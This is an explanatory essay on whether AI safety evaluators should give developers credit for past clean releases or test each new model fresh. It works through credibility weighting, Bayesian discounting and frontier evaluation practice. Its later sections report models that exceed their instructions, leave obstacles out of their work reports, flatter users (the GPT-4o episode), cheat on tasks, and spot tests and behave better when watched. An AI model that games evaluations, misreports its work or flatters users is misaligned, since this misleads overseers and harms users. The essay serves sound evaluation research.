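# Should AI safety assurance rely on a developer's track record or judge each model alone?

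## Two kinds of evidence about whether an AI model is safe

AI safety assurance is the work of establishing, with evidence that outsiders can check, whether an AI model is likely to cause serious harm. Government institutes, independent testers and AI companies all take part. Some of the evidence is about how the model behaves in tests and, after release, in use. Other evidence is about the company that developed it, including how its earlier models turned out, whether it kept its promises and how it protects its systems today. Regulators and evaluators have to decide how much a company's good track record may substitute for tests of its newest model.

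Suppose a developer has released ten models without a serious incident and now submits an eleventh, more capable than any of them. The evaluator could run every test from the beginning, or it could rely on the developer's record and skip the tests that all ten earlier models passed. It has to decide which tests, if any, the record justifies skipping.

The pace in this example is realistic. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of the safety documents that AI companies publish, lists nine OpenAI models from April 2025 to September 2026. OpenAI followed them with GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 in November. By this count, it released eleven models in about nineteen months. An evaluator who assessed each model from scratch would have to start over roughly every two months for just one of many developers.

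### Frontier models and the documents that come with them

The eleventh model is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, defines frontier models as those within one year of the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer ones overtake it. The proposal concentrates on frontier models because, other things equal, people understand the newest and most capable systems least.

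A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. In others, called red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. Alignment evaluations test whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended or deceives people and oversteps its authority when it works alone.

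Developers report the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical risks, the automation of AI research, cyberattacks, safeguards, and the model's behavior as an agent operating a computer. It also compares the model with its predecessors. Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

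Later safety documents often rely on earlier ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, supplements another model's card but still lists many tests for Terra, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and respect for warnings. Relying on an earlier model's documents is different from relying on the developer's track record, because it depends on a claim that the new model or its safeguards resemble the old ones. A company with a terrible track record could truthfully make the same claim.

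The last document is the safety framework, a company policy that lists which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, found twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. In a framework, a developer makes promises about all of its models, and each new system card gives outsiders a chance to check whether the developer kept them.

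### Outcomes, conduct and practices

Model-level evidence comes from testing one model, red-teaming it and monitoring it in use. Developer-level evidence covers the developer's history, procedures, staff, security and governance. It has three parts that an evaluator should keep separate.

| Evidence | What an evaluator would look at for the eleventh model |
|---|---|
| Model-level | Tests and red-teaming of the eleventh model; monitoring of it after release |
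| Developer-level: past outcomes | Incidents and failures involving the ten earlier models |
| Developer-level: past conduct | Whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, kept its other commitments and reported accurately |
| Developer-level: present practices | Current security, staffing, release procedures and lines of responsibility |

A track record consists of past outcomes and past conduct. It does not include present practices, although people who speak of a "responsible developer" tend to mean all three. The same event can also change category over time. If the tenth model misbehaves in use, that is model-level evidence about it, and it becomes part of the developer's track record when the eleventh model arrives.

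A firm can do well on one part and badly on another. Suppose it skipped half the tests in its own framework and nothing went wrong, perhaps because its models were too weak to do much damage. Its outcomes would look good despite its poor conduct. A more candid rival that investigates and publishes every failure will show a longer list of incidents, so an evaluator who only counts incidents will wrongly rank the first firm higher.

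A developer's practices can change overnight while its track record stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a developer that quietly abolishes an internal mechanism meant to guard against theft or sabotage. Its record the next day is as good as it was before. Conversely, a new company may have excellent security but no track record.

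An evaluator can use a company's description of its practices to decide what to inspect, but needs other evidence to establish that the practices work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains models in isolated environments during research, monitors them in internal use and responds to incidents. The audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues shows what material an evaluator would need to check whether staff follow such procedures. At the lowest of its four levels of assurance, auditors see written statements, an organisation chart and a list of key staff. At the next level, they read decision records, release checklists and information on previous incidents, and interview staff across several departments to compare practice with policy. Past incidents are one item on that level's long list, most of which concerns how the company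 works now.

### What a good record can buy

Reputational credit is lighter, faster or less frequent scrutiny that a developer receives because of a good track record. For the eleventh model it could take these forms:

- **Fewer tests.** The evaluator drops, for example, the biological-weapons tests that all ten earlier models passed.
- **A faster decision.** The evaluator requires the same evidence from everyone but takes this developer's file first, or spends less time on it.
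- **Self-certification.** The developer runs the tests, and the evaluator accepts its statement that the model passed.
- **Lighter monitoring.** After release, the evaluator asks for fewer reports or inspects less often.

These concessions carry quite different risks. Moving a developer to the front of the queue doesn't reduce the information an evaluator gets. Dropping a test removes information about one model. Self-certification keeps the information but removes the independent check on it, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification and deference under commercial pressure. Lighter monitoring does harm more slowly. Incidents that nobody looks for don't enter the record, so it stays clean and continues to count in the developer's favor.

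A developer's track record can earn it credit even without a written rule. Drug approval regulates the molecule even more than the firm, yet Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that a firm's good standing with the regulator can still raise its chance of approval and shorten its wait. An AI evaluator who has dealt with the same safety team ten times could easily come to favor that developer in a similar way without deciding to.

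A regulator can penalize developers for bad safety records without rewarding good ones. It might require the full set of tests from every developer and add inspections for those that have concealed incidents or broken commitments. It could instead reduce the requirements for developers with good records and apply only the normal requirements to those with bad ones.

A regulator that wrongly penalises a developer for its record causes unnecessary testing and delay, which may be considerable, while one that wrongly gives credit may let a dangerous model reach the public without the test that would have caught it. Credit also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a company with no history faces heavier tests than an incumbent with a clean record. Under a rule that only penalises bad records, both face the same tests.

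### Whom a law covers, what it requires and what counts as proof

Arguments about whether to regulate the developer or the model often mix three questions: which companies or products the law covers, what it requires of them, and what evidence is enough to show that they have met the requirement. A developer's track record and a test of the model are alternatives only for the third question.

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, illustrates the difference. The passage that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes requires a "large frontier developer" to publish and comply with a safety framework. The duty falls on the developer, but the framework must apply to its frontier models and describe how the developer assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

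The choice of which companies or models a law covers does not determine what evidence of safety it must require. A legislature could follow Ball and Ramakrishnan in using features of a company, such as its research spending, to decide whether the law applies, and still demand complete, fresh tests of every model. It could also cover individual models above some level of capability and let the developer's past releases count towards approval. Someone can therefore consistently favour regulating companies and reject reputational credit altogether.

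### The argument for each side

The argument for looking at the developer starts from Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." A widely used model's safety depends on the filters, access rules and monitoring around it, all of which the developer can change after testing. Switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter may raise the risk even though the model itself stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They count it among several "abstraction errors," in which an auditor correctly judges one part of a company but wrongly assumes the finding holds for the whole.

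Testing a model can miss other dangers. A thief may copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, and run it without safeguards. The company may also be using a riskier version internally while evaluators examine the public one. In both cases, tests of the eleventh model could find no problems. The tests also depend on the developer's good faith, because the developer supplies the model, the access and much of the background information. Knowing how a company governs itself helps an auditor judge how far to trust what it supplies.

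This is a strong reason to inspect the company, but a weak reason to rely on its track record. Theft, unannounced internal use and changed filters depend on the company's current practices, and ten earlier releases may reveal nothing about them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the organisation as well as its systems, without relaxing scrutiny of either.

The better argument for relying on a track record is that it comes from real use. Tests are artificial, and models increasingly recognise them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an account of an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some models can distinguish an evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra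 showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a model may behave well because it recognises the test, then experience with ordinary users across ten models is useful evidence. Expert testers are also scarce, and time spent on a careful developer leaves less for a careless one. A developer that can lose its privileges also has a reason to prevent incidents, though it has a reason to hide them too.

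The case for judging each model alone, by contrast, rests on how much changes from one release to the next. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its instructions allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The index of system cards dates the two models two months apart. The newer model did better, but an evaluator who had assumed the older model's result still applied would have been badly wrong about it.

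New models can also be less safe in some ways than earlier ones, even when the same company follows much the same procedures. According to Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks and partly compensated by adjusting what they refuse. The models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's good practice here was to test the new models, and credit for its track record might allow it to skip that step.

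New capabilities pose the greatest difficulty for relying on a track record. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of further AI. However well OpenAI's earlier releases had gone, they could not have shown how the company would manage a public model with that ability. Similarly, if the imaginary eleventh model can do something dangerous that none of the other ten could, its developer's clean record includes no test of that danger.

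## How much a clean record can prove about the next model

A careless developer can release ten models in a row without a serious incident if it is lucky. A clean record therefore proves less when a careless developer could easily have achieved it by luck.

### The upper limit after zero failures

Suppose each of a developer's releases has the same probability *p* of being seriously flawed, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean releases in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 26%, the chance of ten clean releases in a row is 5%. Statisticians call 26% the 95% upper limit for this record, because a developer with any higher flaw rate would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving it.

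For longer records, *p* can be estimated as roughly 3/*n*. This approximately solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, recommends using it before calling an operation safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

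After 20 clean releases, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean releases, or more than 400 years at OpenAI's recent pace.

Each past release counts as only one trial when predicting how a developer's next model will behave, even if millions of people have used that release. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish between predicting the behavior of a new copy of an existing design, for which engineers can use experience with other copies, and predicting the behavior of a new design, for which they need experience with other designs. A billion conversations with the tenth model are therefore excellent evidence about that model, but they provide only one example of the developer producing a safe model when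 the question is how the eleventh will behave.

Even for a single design, a long service record guarantees less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some time without failing should give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. They also mention that Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

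### Weighing a developer's history against its class

The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic, and it ignores what the evaluator knows about other developers. Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance premiums, have a standard way of using both kinds of information. A customer with a short claims history pays a premium based partly on that history and partly on the average for similar customers:

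estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × class average, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *K*)

*Z* is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that rests on the customer's own history. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Before looking at a developer's record, the evaluator describes how flaw rates vary across developers with a Beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. This curve works like an imaginary record of *a* flawed releases and *b* sound ones, so its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the developer then makes *n* real releases, of which *x* are flawed, Bayes' theorem adds the real record to the imaginary one, and the new average is (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Writing *K* for *a* + *b* and *m* for the class average *a*/*K*, we can split this fraction in two:

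(*a* + *x*)/(*K* + *n*) = [*n*/(*n* + *K*)] × (*x*/*n*) + [*K*/(*n* + *K*)] × *m*

The first bracket is *Z*. *K* is the number of releases a developer needs before its own history counts as much as the class average. *K* is large if developers are all much alike, because a good run is then probably luck, and small if they differ widely, because a good run is then stronger evidence about the developer.

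In this example, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, 10% of releases in a class are seriously flawed on average, and *K* = 10. These figures correspond to a Beta(1,9) curve, on which about 37% of developers have a flaw rate below 5% and about 13% have one above 20%. Ten clean releases give *Z* = 10/20, so the estimated chance that the eleventh model is seriously flawed falls halfway from 10% to zero, to 5%. Ten more clean releases would lower it only to 3.3%. If one of the first ten had been flawed, the estimate after those ten would still be 10%.

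Littlewood and Strigini applied the same reasoning to a development method that had always succeeded. Starting from complete ignorance, they put the chance of another success after *n* successes at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the credibility formula with a class average of 50% and *K* = 2. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 8.3%. They called such results "rather disappointing."

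The estimate depends heavily on *K*. With the class average still at 10%, ten clean releases lower the estimate to 1.7% if *K* is 2, but only to 8.3% if *K* is 50. An insurer can estimate *K* from thousands of policyholders, but METR found only twelve companies with a frontier safety policy, so an AI evaluator would have to choose *K* largely by judgment.

### Discounting releases that differ from the new one

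So far each past release has counted in full, which assumes that the eleventh model is drawn from the same population as the first ten. An evaluator who doubts this can count each release as a fraction of one. If the fraction is 0.3, ten clean releases count as three, *Z* drops to 3/13, and the estimate rises from 5% to 7.7%, which removes more than half of the record's benefit.

Drug statisticians do the same when they reuse data from an earlier trial. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in January 2026, describes a "power prior" with a discounting factor between 0 and 1. A patient from the old trial counts as much as a patient in the new one if the factor is 1, and not at all if it is 0.

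The guidance explains the need for discounting with trials in children that borrow results from adults. Without a discount, the adult results alone would meet the usual standard for success, and they would often outweigh the children's results, whatever those were. An undiscounted safety record could likewise outweigh a handful of tests on a new model.

The evaluator cannot use the mathematics to check whether 0.3 is the right fraction. The FDA asks companies to justify the amount they borrow by how relevant the old data are, including how recent they are and whether the old study measured the same thing. Companies should fix the method in advance and show that they did not pick out the favourable studies. They should also report the "effective sample size," the number of new patients who would provide as much information as the borrowed data. In this example, the record's effective sample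 size is three releases, which is easier to argue about than a factor of 0.3.

A fixed factor stays the same even if the new results look nothing like the old ones. The guidance therefore also describes dynamic methods, which borrow less from the old data as the new data diverge from it. One is a mixture prior, which combines a curve based on the old data with a vague one and shifts weight between them as new results arrive. An evaluator using it would rely less on the developer's record if early tests of the eleventh model differed greatly from those of the first ten.

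The comparison with drugs is limited. The FDA's examples of borrowing use data from earlier trials of the same drug, from other groups of patients or from comparison treatments. The agency cites results for closely related drugs as a reason for scepticism, when several of those drugs have failed. Giving a developer credit for its other models goes further than any of these examples.

Discounting a clean record also can't raise the estimate above the class average. A discount factor of zero returns it to 10%, and that average comes from older, weaker models. If the eleventh model has a dangerous capability that its predecessors lacked, the evaluator may need a higher starting point. With a starting point of 20% and the same *K*, ten clean releases counted at 0.3 each give an estimate of about 15%, which is higher than the original 10% average for a developer with no record.

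### Adding a test of the new model

Suppose the evaluator then tests the eleventh model, using a test that flags 80% of seriously flawed models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models from developers without a record, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The test passes 20 of the flawed models and 810 of the sound ones, so 2.4% of the models that pass are flawed. Out of 1,000 models from developers with ten clean releases, 50 are flawed. The test passes 10 of these and 855 of the sound ones, so 1.2% of the models that pass are flawed.

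The next table repeats the calculation for a test that catches only 30% of flawed models. Real tests may be that weak, for instance because models can recognise them.

| Developer's record | Risk with no test | After passing the 80% test | After passing the 30% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Ten clean releases, each counted as 0.3 | 7.7% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Ten clean releases, counted in full | 5% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

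An evaluator who could use the 80% test but skips it for the established developer accepts a 5% risk, twice that of a complete newcomer's model that has passed. Passing the test lowers the estimated risk as much as 31 clean releases would, and by the time any frontier developer had released that many models, its early ones would be irrelevant.

The 30% test reverses the comparison. A newcomer's model that has passed it still carries an 8% risk, more than an untested model from the established developer, and a pass is weaker evidence of safety than three clean releases. The record roughly halves the risk after either test, but this removes only 1.2 percentage points after the strong test, compared with about four after the weak one, because the strong test leaves less risk to halve.

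A developer's record also affects how likely a failed test is to be a false alarm. If the 80% test flags a newcomer's model, there is a 47% chance that the model has a serious flaw. For a developer with ten clean releases, the chance is 30%, which is still too high to ignore the failed test.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a successful development process with a long clean test of the new product would raise confidence, but not dramatically. They had in mind systems such as aircraft controls, where the target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and neither kind of evidence is nearly enough to show that a system meets that target.

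### "Proven in use" and the cautious assessor

Safety engineers use a kind of track-record argument called "proven in use", which holds that a component needs less fresh evidence of safety if it has worked for long enough with few enough failures. Such arguments form part of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and EN 50129, a railway standard, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

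Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that the standards do not specify how much weight an assessment should give to a belief that the new system is no worse than the old one. Assessors therefore tend either to reuse the old evidence in full or to throw it away.

Researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference over the past fifteen years or so to try to fill this gap. An early paper, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), starts from the "inevitability of uncertainty" about any safety claim. The credibility formula requires a complete curve of prior beliefs, but a cautious assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that this software fails at most once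 in 10,000 uses." Many curves fit this statement, and conservative Bayesian inference reports the result for the worst of them.

If the assessor is 90% sure that the software meets its claimed failure rate, then in the worst case the remaining 10% of doubt covers software that fails every time. Before any testing, the expected failure rate could then be as high as 10%, nearly all of it from that doubt.

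*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a new system that replaces an old one. If the old system's failure rate is *p* and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate can be as high as 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). If the eleventh model's predecessors have a flaw rate of 5% and the evaluator is 90% sure that the new model is no worse, its expected flaw rate can be as high as 14.5%, which is above the class average. The evaluator would have to be about 95% sure to bring that ceiling below 10%.

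Zhao and colleagues worked through a similar case in which a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Before those miles, the assessor was 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, so the 69 million miles are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as one. The company then updates the software. An assessor who is certain that the update made nothing worse needs no new miles. One who is 99% certain needs the new version to drive about 19 million miles without a fatality, and one who is 80% certain needs about 170 million.

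The last figure is more than the old version originally needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old car started with strong independent evidence of good design, while there is only an 80% belief that the new one is no worse. They also found that, beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old version *increase* the miles required of the new one. This is because an extraordinarily long clean run suggests that the old version was close to perfect, so the new one could easily be worse.

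Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car and its software the same and changed only the season. With 90% confidence that summer driving was no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted as much as about 120 summer ones, an exchange rate of 0.12, and extra winter driving added less and less. This rate comes from a worst case, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.3 above. Still, 0.3 seems high for a new AI model when a change of season alone can make past evidence count for so much less.

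Littlewood and colleagues show that an evaluator who avoids these complications by treating the new system as a copy of the old one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be no worse. An upgrade might turn a very unreliable system, which testing would soon have exposed, into a moderately unreliable one that usually passes. In one of their examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 uses on average, and the new one then passes 100,000 tests. The cautious estimate for the new system is 2.6 failures per 100,000 uses, whereas carrying over the old system's curve gives about 0.9.

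An AI developer that fixes every failure its tests reveal will produce models that fail those tests less often, but the remaining failures will tend to be the ones its tests miss.

More cautious assumptions, however, can raise the number of clean runs required about tenfold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean runs it takes to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 uses without failing. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602. An assessor who commits to only a few points on that distribution, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861.

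Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to this approach. "It is better to be candid than conservative," they write, because a figure inflated for safety can mislead whoever uses it in a later decision. On their view, the evaluator should estimate how likely a serious flaw would be if the eleventh model did turn out worse than its predecessors. If that chance is 50%, the 14.5% ceiling becomes an estimate of 9.5%. If it is only the class average of 10%, the estimate is 5.5%. Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. An evaluator deciding where to send scarce testers needs the best estimate for each developer, while one deciding whether to drop a test for a catastrophic capability should know the ceiling.

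### Where the assumptions break down

All of these calculations treat past releases as independent trials, but developers often release several versions of what is essentially one model, with the same training methods and safeguards. If ten releases amount to only three independent designs, the 95% upper limit rises from 26% to 63%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when outcomes may be correlated, a growing run of clean results can eventually lower the assessor's confidence.

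A clean record may also just mean that nobody has found the flaws. If only half of all seriously flawed releases ever come to light, ten apparently clean releases bring the estimate down to 6.8% instead of 5%, and the upper limit doubles to 52%. Delay in discovering flaws has much the same effect. A model released last month has had only weeks to go wrong, so the newest releases, which most resemble the next one, provide the least evidence.

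When a flaw comes to light, the developer will usually fix it and may ask to restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. For the program that needed 4,602 clean runs, one failure raises the total number of runs needed to 9,229.

The record also has to include the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad use the example of a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. They found that logs that record only "failure", without specifying which kind, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An AI incident count that combines needless refusals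 with dangerous answers has the same defect.

The most serious problem arises when the developer runs its own tests. A developer with poor tests will miss flaws in both its old models and its new one, so the record and the test are not independent, although the table above treats them as if they were. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is negligent, meaning that its tests never flag anything and it never reports an incident. A negligent developer will always have a clean record, and its new model will always pass but still carry the average 10% risk. A conscientious developer, with flaw rates spread as before, has a 47% chance of ten clean releases and then an 87% chance that its next model passes, so the chance of both is about 41%.

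A negligent developer is therefore more than twice as likely as a conscientious one to produce spotless results, so an evaluator who sees them should raise the probability of negligence from 20% to 38%. The risk that the eleventh model is seriously flawed is then 4.5%, nearly four times the 1.2% in the table. If an outside body runs the 80% test instead and the model passes, the risk falls to 1.6%, even though the evaluator still relies on the developer's own account of its first ten releases.

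## What tests of a single model can and cannot show

The 80% and 30% figures in that example were invented. Nobody knows the sensitivity of a real pre-release assessment, which combines dozens of tests with a good deal of expert judgment. Sensitivity depends on how much access the testers get, how hard they work to draw out the model's abilities, and which dangers they think to look for.

### From access to a decision

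The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets concrete standards for most of this work. Its Appendix 3 covers the evaluation of models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind the safety chapter. Georgetown University's CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

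Testers need more access to a model than the public chat window gives, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens looks much like one that can't answer it. The Code therefore asks companies to give testers, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning and readings of its internal activity. Testers should also receive past test results and relevant details of the training data. The Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods, and that time has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests.

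The next stage is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. Testers may give it more computing time, better prompts, extra tools or further training. The Code requires them to be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and to give it at least the tools it will have in ordinary use. They also need engineers to find software bugs and stray refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

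In dangerous-capability tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams use the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the company judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

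Testers also examine the model's behavior. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit that scored the model on misleading users, cooperating with misuse and taking harmful steps on its own initiative.

Safeguards need separate tests, because a company may release a dangerous model because it relies on the filters around it to prevent harm. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but only Fable, the version for general use, has the stricter blocks on biology and hacking. Under the Code, testers should attack such protections and estimate how likely the protections are to weaken over time. They should test a safeguard more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on it.

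Finally, the company compares the results with the risk thresholds it set in its safety framework. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. This stage involves more judgment than the word "threshold" suggests. In a test of how well models run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but they presumably applied before the model took the test too. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the biology results, asking what number would have been high enough to cross the threshold.

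The Code also requires outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already assessed or when a company searches early and finds nobody qualified. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself.

### Why a new version needs new tests

Mythos 5.1 was better than its predecessors in some respects and worse in others, and it would have been hard to guess which. It resisted hidden instructions in web pages and files better than any earlier Claude model on one outside benchmark. It was also less likely to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. Its overall misbehavior score was better than that of Mythos 5, released three months earlier, and slightly worse than that of Claude Opus 5.

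The smaller Claude Sonnet models show the same unevenness. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but slightly easier to misdirect with harmful standing instructions.

Even an update that keeps the model's name can change its behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

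OpenAI had run its usual checks. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users, but also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide. In-house experts spent time talking to the model, and a small group of users tried it. The automated results generally looked good and the users liked the model. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the good test results and user feedback, and it decided to release the model.

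The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

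OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality could block a launch even when the only evidence was expert opinion, and that it would announce small updates as well as large ones.

This episode supports testing every version, but it also shows the limits of what tests can prove. An outside evaluator who repeated all of OpenAI's tests would have passed the update too. An evaluator who had asked to see the expert testers' comments, and how managers dealt with them, might have held it back. That evaluator would have learned about the model from the comments and about the company from its decision to overrule them.

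### What the tests miss

Sometimes the tests are too easy. When METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Weak elicitation also hides ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. Models were shown records of conversations and asked, in several wordings, whether each came from a test or real use. Wordings that worked very well for one model could do little better than guessing for another. An evaluator who reuses last year's prompts on this year's model may therefore record a weakness that the model doesn't have.

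All twelve models distinguished tests from real conversations far better than chance when the wording of the question was chosen separately for each model. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. The newest model was the best at this in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so otherwise.

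Whether models act on what they notice matters more, and the evidence on this conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's remark about being in a test makes little difference to what it does next. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason, according to a passage reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025). The company did not trust those results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

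Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it recognized when it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A model may behave well when it thinks someone is watching, or recklessly when it thinks that nothing in a simulation is real.

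A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can suddenly start to affect how models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, an evaluator who concluded from Fable 5.1 that such awareness makes little difference would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

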